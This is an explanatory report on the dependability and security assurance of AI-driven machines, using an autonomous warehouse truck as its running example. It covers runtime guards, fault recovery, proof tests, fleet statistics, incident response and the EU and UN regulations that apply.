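Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the fullest case for simple monitors, or "guards", in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue that testing alone cannot justify confidence in very low failure rates. Engineers also need to understand how a component works, and they do not understand neural networks well enough, so a system should rely on them as little as possible. If a conventional guard can detect every dangerous situation and respond safely, the safety claim depends on the guard, and the system stays safe even when the network fails in ways nobody predicted.

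Their clearest example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check the drone's position and override the AI at the boundary. They also suggest changing the task so that a simple check like this can work, such as giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track. A warehouse could do the same by keeping people out of some aisles.

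Perception is difficult to guard because the guard must identify what is in front of the truck before it can detect that the network is wrong, and conventional software is bad at recognising people in images. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) warns that traditional monitors often assume that perception is reliable. If the network misses a pedestrian and the guard relies on the network's list of objects, the guard will not intervene to prevent the collision. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that monitors can avoid this problem by using redundant sources of observation, but that clear safety rules for the network itself are hard to write.

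Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept this objection. A guard without AI can have strong assurance but may respond crudely, and improving its perception requires AI, which removes that assurance. In their example, a car's network correctly identifies a cardboard box that the car can drive over, but the guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at junctions.

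Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding layers of protection. A nuclear plant has a normal control system, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system with the strongest assurance. The middle layer makes emergency shutdowns rarer, but the safety claim does not depend on it. In a car, a second AI system with different perception could fill that role. They would not simply multiply the two AI systems' failure rates, because some scenes are hard for every system and nobody can prove that the failures are independent.

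A simple guard can sometimes do better than a sophisticated one. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that slowed the car for any solid object ahead would not have needed to classify her correctly.

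There is therefore a strong case for a simple guard on the truck, which moves slowly and can safely stop for any obstacle. A short-range laser scanner would not need to distinguish a worker from a pallet, which it could not do anyway, because the truck would stop for either. The network could still slow the truck earlier for a person who looks likely to step out. The case is weaker on a motorway, where braking hard for every uncertain shape would itself cause crashes.

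### Stopping, slowing down and starting again

A full stop is not the only safe response. Huang and colleagues divide the space around their robot into zones. It stops if a person is in the nearest zone, slows down if she is a little further away, and otherwise runs at full speed. Their rule for the minimum distance is:

distance ≥ speed × signal delay + 1.5 × braking distance

For the truck at the packing station, the delay before braking is 200 milliseconds, so the rule gives 10 centimetres plus 18.75, or about 29 in total, but the woman is only 25 centimetres away. The budget appeared sufficient only because it assumed that the brakes would perform perfectly.

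Slowing down also makes sense when one of two channels fails. The truck could continue on the other at walking pace or less. In the robot, a full reboot of one channel took about 40 seconds, during which the second carried on alone. If the remaining accelerator has a dangerous fault rate of 50 FIT, the chance of such a fault during the reboot is about one in two billion. An attacker could make a fault in that time far more likely by forcing the first channel to reboot and then attacking the second.

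Isolation limits that opportunity. The brake controller can ignore any message from the suspect channel that would release the brake, and the truck can disconnect from the site's network in case the attack came from there. The truck must be able to protect people without that connection, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also calls for local protection that keeps working when remote services are lost.

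Once the truck has stopped and the evidence is saved, its computer can reload the network's weights from a trusted copy in memory that ordinary programs cannot write to. It should check the copy's signature before loading it and test the network on stored pictures of people afterwards. The radiation and electromagnetic tests showed that reloading clears some errors but others need a restart. Neither repairs a worn circuit, so if a test still fails after a restart, the truck should stay where it is until someone replaces the part.

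Choosing which trusted copy to reload can be difficult. If the latest update is malicious, reloading it restores the attack. An older version would avoid this, but the truck normally rejects old versions because they may contain known flaws. The maker can approve a single earlier version as a fallback and withdraw that approval if someone finds a serious flaw in it. Passing these tests shows only that the machine works again, so deciding whether to put it back into service requires wider evidence.

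### When stopping is dangerous, or what the attacker wants

A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 15 metres in half a second and may need many more seconds to reach the hard shoulder, so something must keep steering it after a failure. NVIDIA's safety report on autonomous vehicles distinguishes systems that hand control back to a driver after a failure from more automated ones, which must keep operating until they reach a "minimal-risk condition". A car in the second group needs either a third channel or a reliable way to tell which of two disagreeing channels still works. The working channel needs its own power, sensors and access to the steering.

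Even a controlled stop can put other people in danger. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of incidents that San Francisco reported in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. They also point out that shutting down a nuclear plant can be complex and require expert staff. The truck could block a fire exit or stop on a ramp with an unstable load. In a smaller example from *Physical AI* (2026), a robot carrying a mug can put it down only if a suitable surface is within reach. The designer therefore has to choose a fallback for each place and task. The designer also has to test the safeguards both individually and together, because a shared failure can defeat several of them.

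If an attacker only wants to halt the warehouse, the damage depends on how quickly the trucks recover. At GPUThor's rate of about one uncorrectable memory error an hour, a truck would lose about 1 per cent of its working time if it recovered automatically in 40 seconds, and a third if each stop required a half-hour visit from a technician.

Fast recovery therefore makes the attack less worthwhile, but it also gives an attacker who wants to hurt someone unlimited attempts. A sensible compromise is to allow one or two automatic restarts and then switch the suspect network off. The truck could then use its laser scanner and a conventional program to reach a parking area, driving slowly enough for the scanner alone to prevent a collision. The attacker would still have slowed the warehouse down, but ignoring alarms to keep the trucks moving would be worse, because a false alarm and a blinded detector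 can look the same until someone steps into the aisle.

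## How confidence is kept and restored in service

A safety case depends on assumptions that can stop being true while the truck is in service. It may assume that ECC is on, that only the maker's programs run on the GPU, that the truck can stop within 2 metres, and that people cross its path a few times an hour. To keep the case valid, the maker has to check each assumption regularly and decide in advance what to do if one no longer holds. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, also recommends collecting field data and considering action when a system's safety assumptions fail.

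### Configuration records and known vulnerabilities

A configuration record lists what each truck contains, including its chip and memory types, firmware, compiler version, the hash of its network weights, and settings such as ECC. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) recommends controlling the configuration of hardware, software, data, algorithms and third-party code throughout a system's life.

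The record has to show which software and hardware versions run together. Tesla's short circuits occurred only when certain software ran on certain hardware, so a check of each version separately could have passed every affected car.

Good records also let an operator respond to a new attack. When researchers published GPUThor, an operator with such records could have listed every truck that had an affected card or had ECC switched off, instead of having someone open up 10,000 trucks to check. On Ladkin's scale, a known flaw needs a new review once a working exploit exists.

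### Proof tests

A proof test is a periodic test for dangerous faults that the built-in checks miss. Suppose the truck has a backup brake that it needs only if the main brake fails. Undetected faults disable the backup at a rate of 1,000 FIT, and the truck works 5,000 hours a year for ten years. If each test finds every fault and a technician repairs it at once, the average chance that the backup is out of order is:

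failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

The calculation divides by two because a fault occurs, on average, halfway between two tests. The second row of the table assumes that the test misses 10 per cent of faults, which then remain for the rest of the ten years.

| Quality of the test | Tested yearly | Tested monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Finds every fault | 0.25% | 0.02% |
| Misses 10% of faults | 0.48% | 0.27% |

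A yearly test that finds every fault is slightly better than a monthly test that misses a tenth of them. The maker should therefore find out which faults the test misses before running it more often.

For the truck's main safety function, the test should cover everything from lens to brake. A technician could push a dummy into the truck's path and measure the stopping distance, flip a bit in memory to confirm that ECC reports it, and block the brake messages to confirm that the timer stops the truck. ISO/IEC suggests repeating an on-site stopping test several times and testing human detection on a large database whose size depends on the target failure rate. Both are necessary because even if the truck stops for the dummy 20 times out of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

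### Indicators and the reviews they trigger

A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a claim in the safety case, with a threshold beyond which the claim is in doubt. One indicator for the truck could be the number of corrected memory errors. At the rate assumed earlier, each truck should have 0.4 natural bit flips a year on average. By chance alone, about eight of the 10,000 trucks would have four or more in a year, so a threshold of four would send several healthy trucks for inspection. Probably none would have six, so a threshold of six would almost never send a healthy truck for inspection.

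The table gives other observations and the review that each should trigger.

| Observation | Claim in doubt | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Six corrected memory errors in one truck in a year | Bit flips are rare and random | Test the memory and look for an unapproved program |
| A chip repeats a wrong result | The chip is sound | Replace it and recheck the failure rate for that type |
| The truck starts braking later than its time budget allows | The truck reacts in time | Review timing and speed limits |
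| Weights do not match the approved hash | The truck runs the approved network | Withdraw the truck and start a security investigation |
| Several trucks show the same error after an update | The update is correct | Halt the update and review it across the fleet |
| People cross the truck's path twice as often as expected | The hazard analysis fits the site | Redo the hazard analysis |
| Someone publishes an attack on the truck's type of memory | The defences are adequate | Review vulnerabilities and settings |
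| A worker has a near miss and no alarm sounds | The checks detect dangerous failures | Investigate both the training and possible corruption |

### What 30 million hours would show

ISO/IEC also suggests using an approved system's incident statistics as continuing evidence of its safety. A long record without failures is valuable, but it takes many hours to support a demanding claim. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is:

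chance of no failures = e^(−rate × hours)

At a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 100 FIT, the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5 per cent after about 30 million hours. If a fleet runs that long without a failure, its rate is therefore below 10⁻⁷ per hour with 95 per cent confidence. Even one failure makes the required test considerably longer.

| Failures during the test | Hours needed | Time for 1,000 machines running continuously |
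|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 1,250 days |
| 1 | 47 million | about 1,980 days |
| 2 | 63 million | about 2,620 days |

The 10,000 trucks together work 50 million hours a year, so they could reach 30 million in about seven months. But the calculation assumes that someone would have noticed every dangerous failure. If people notice only half of them, 30 million hours without a noticed failure show a rate below 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, not 10⁻⁷. A detector that always reports "nobody there" may also go unnoticed while the trucks work in empty aisles.

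### Why a change can restart the count

The hours also have to come from systems that behave alike. A retrained network may miss people the old one detected, and a different share of bit flips may be dangerous to it. If the maker replaces the network every three months, each version works for only 12.5 million hours. Even with no failures in that time, engineers could conclude only that the version's failure rate is below 240 FIT, so no version could demonstrate 100 FIT from its own record. ISO/IEC warns of an extreme case, in which a model that keeps improving in service moves steadily away from the behaviour engineers tested.

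A new chip can have the same effect even if the network is unchanged. On the Delta supercomputer, for example, the weakest component changed from one GPU generation to the next.

The maker can sometimes keep part of the record. If only the network has changed, experience with the brake and with the rate of raw memory errors still applies. The maker has to show which parts the change could have affected, and the compiler bug that affected Anthropic's models shows that this can be hard to judge.

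After a new attack method appears, the service record is as useful as before for estimating random faults but nearly worthless for estimating attacks. Thirty million hours without an attack may mean only that nobody knew how to carry one out. Once someone publishes working code, the hourly risk may be far higher than it was at any time in that period.

### Returning a truck to service

Suppose a truck stops because its AI model's weights no longer match the approved hash. The cause could be a failing memory chip, a botched update or an intruder. The truck has already braked and saved its error records, so the technician has time to find the cause.

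To preserve evidence, the technician should isolate the truck from the network before trying a restart, then copy the memory, logs and settings to separate storage with the power still on. Switching off the power erases the working memory, which may hold the only copy of a malicious program, and an intruder could delete that program while the truck is still connected. A hash of the copy makes it possible to show later that nobody has changed it.

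Investigators then look for the cause, using the four kinds of evidence and the rerun of recorded frames described earlier. They also need a rule for when to stop looking, because makers could not reproduce the fault in 36 per cent of the chips that Google returned. If they find no cause, the cautious choice is to replace the whole computer and keep the old one for study.

Restoring the weights is enough after a particle strike, but an intruder may also have changed the firmware or copied the truck's keys. After a suspected attack, the technician should therefore reinstall all the software from signed copies that the truck could not have altered, and issue new keys. Otherwise a system can restart with the attackers still in its network, as the Saudi refinery apparently did after its first shutdown.

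The retest has to run long enough to catch the suspected fault. If an error used to appear about every ten hours, 30 hours without it gives 95 per cent confidence that the repair has at least reduced its rate. Google's defective accelerators typically gave one wrong output every six or seven weeks, so the same confidence would take four and a half months of continuous testing, and replacing the chip is much quicker. The technician should also repeat the proof test, since a repair can disturb a connector or leave ECC switched off.

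Meanwhile, the maker has to check the rest of the fleet. Even if a sample of 300 trucks were clean, about 100 of the 10,000 could still be altered. Hashing the weights takes half a second per truck, so the maker has little reason to check only a sample. Hashes do not reveal a worn part, but configuration records can show which trucks contain parts from the same batch.

Someone who did not do the repair should then approve the truck's return, with the agreement of both the safety and security teams. If the cause is still unknown, the approval can carry conditions, such as a lower speed for the first month. Regulators did something similar when they let A320s fly with older software before anyone had established why the JetBlue aircraft pitched down. The last step is to correct the safety case, because the truck should not go back to work under an assumption that has proved false.

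### Patching quickly or revalidating first

A security team wants to install a patch before attackers use the flaw, while a safety team wants to check first that the patch doesn't break anything. Both have good reasons. GPUThor shows how quickly a defence can become inadequate, and the Airbus and Tesla cases show that an update can expose a weakness in hardware that had worked well.

Releasing the patch to a few trucks first gives limited evidence that it is safe. If 100 trucks run it for a week without a dangerous failure, the trial shows only that such failures occur less than once every 3,200 hours, a limit about 3,000 times the target rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The trial would catch a patch that stops the trucks from starting, but a trial in July would miss a fault that appears only in cold weather.

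Separating the parts is the best way to reduce the conflict. If the person detector has its own chip and memory, the maker can patch the route planner or the network equipment within a day without changing the safety function. If the flaw is in the detector's own software, engineers have to revalidate the patch, but the operator can often block the attack in the meantime by disconnecting the trucks from the network, removing an unneeded program or lowering the speed limit. If none of these measures works and attackers are already using the flaw, the trucks should stop. ISO/IEC calls updating safety-related software a significant undertaking and advises planning the update procedure from the earliest stages of design.

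An operator can park warehouse trucks for a week if it accepts late deliveries. The choice is harder for ambulances or hospital equipment, because withdrawing them also puts people at risk.

### Standards and guidance

The table separates voluntary documents from law and gives their status in December 2026. A customer or contract can still make a voluntary document compulsory for a particular supplier.

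| Document | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Voluntary guidance | Published January 2024 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Published December 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | Voluntary specification | In draft |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary standard | Published 2021 |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Law in countries that apply them | In force |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
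| EU AI Act | Law | Rules for high-risk AI in products apply from 2 August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers hardware faults briefly. It states that reliable hardware matters as much for AI as for other software, and refers readers to IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 for models of how hardware fails. Its statement that deep neural networks have low vulnerability to soft errors is true of many random bit flips, but too reassuring as a general rule. In tests by Ahmadilivani and colleagues, fewer than six random bit flips sharply reduced the average accuracy of an unprotected vision transformer.

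TR 5469 discusses manipulated inputs and poisoned training data, but it does not address how to control malicious action from a cyber-attack. An engineer who followed it closely could still leave the truck's maintenance port open to attack. Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* stresses that the document is informative and sets no mandatory requirements.

PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. ISO concedes that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements on every product, so the document focuses on how to build a safety argument for each project. Its clause on operation covers re-evaluating the argument periodically, collecting field data, and revalidating and renewing approval after retraining, which is much of what the truck's maker would need.

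The TS 22440 series should eventually fill part of the gap for other industries. BSI explains that existing general functional safety standards do not fully address AI. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project record from the German standards body DIN, the first part will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The second part gives guidance and the third gives examples. Until ISO and IEC publish the series, any supplier advertising compliance with it can be referring only to a draft.

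### Cybersecurity rules for road vehicles

ISO/SAE 21434 covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles from design to disposal. It requires manufacturers who adopt it to monitor for new vulnerabilities, analyse them and respond to incidents after the vehicle is on the road. It does not cover random hardware faults, which ISO 26262 addresses.

UN Regulation 155 makes a similar process a legal condition for selling vehicles in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer must have a certified cybersecurity management system and report the results of its monitoring to the approval authority at least once a year. UN Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to protect software updates against tampering and to assess, before releasing an update, whether it affects an approved system. In the EU, both regulations have applied to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July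 2024.

Regulation 156 therefore deals directly with the conflict between patching and revalidation. It does not specify how much retesting a retrained network needs, so the manufacturer and the authority still have to decide. Neither regulation covers the warehouse truck, which is a machine and not a road vehicle.

### European law for the truck

The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including hardware faults. Redundancy with backup or fail-safe plans can provide this resilience. The article also requires protection against attacks, but it sets no failure rate, so it cannot replace a safety integrity level.

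Other articles of the Act require providers to monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents to national authorities. The law firm Jones Walker gives reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the type and severity of the incident. To preserve evidence, a provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the cause.

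The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed much of this. The high-risk requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as AI for selecting job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Incident reporting starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but the duty covers only high-risk systems. Because the rules that define those systems now start later, it probably has little practical effect on products before August 2028. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

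Besides changing the dates for the truck, the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply directly. The articles on robustness, monitoring and incident reporting are not among them. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which are to apply by 2 August 2028. The truck's maker therefore knows which subjects these requirements will cover but not their wording.

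The truck's person detector clearly counts as a "safety component" under the new definition, because its purpose is to protect people. It is less clear whether the route planner counts, because the European Union excludes AI used solely for efficiency or convenience but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. An attacker could make the planner send trucks past a crowded canteen, so a careful maker would not assume that the exclusion applies.

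From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires that a fault in the hardware or logic of a control system not lead to a hazardous situation. Where the risks call for it, the control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create such a situation. The Regulation also makes part of the configuration record a legal duty. The machine must identify the software it needs for safe operation, collect evidence of changes to that software, and keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

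The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network or another device, including the truck but not cars or medical devices, which have their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours after learning of an actively exploited vulnerability to send an early warning, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, deliver security updates separately from new functions. Separate updates would make revalidation easier because engineers could test a small repair without also testing a retrained network.

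One transitional rule in the AI Act could discourage updates. High-risk systems placed on the market before the new requirements apply must meet them only if their design later changes significantly. The maker of an older medical device might therefore delay a useful redesign to avoid a new assessment. An exemption for changes that only repair a security flaw would reduce that incentive.

### Evidence that the duties work

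A legal duty sets out what a manufacturer must do, but it is not evidence of how much harm is prevented. The AI Act's requirements for products do not apply yet, so their effect cannot be measured. UN Regulations 155 and 156 already apply, and researchers could compare cars approved before and after they took effect. The comparison would be difficult because newer cars also have more software and more connections that attackers can use.

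The beam tests of ECC and the fleet tests at Meta and Google give better evidence for some individual measures, but they do not show that a company with a certified process would notice a tampered truck in time. A regulator could test this more directly by placing harmlessly altered weight files in a few parked trucks, without telling the maintenance staff, and measuring how long the company took to find them and check the rest of the fleet.
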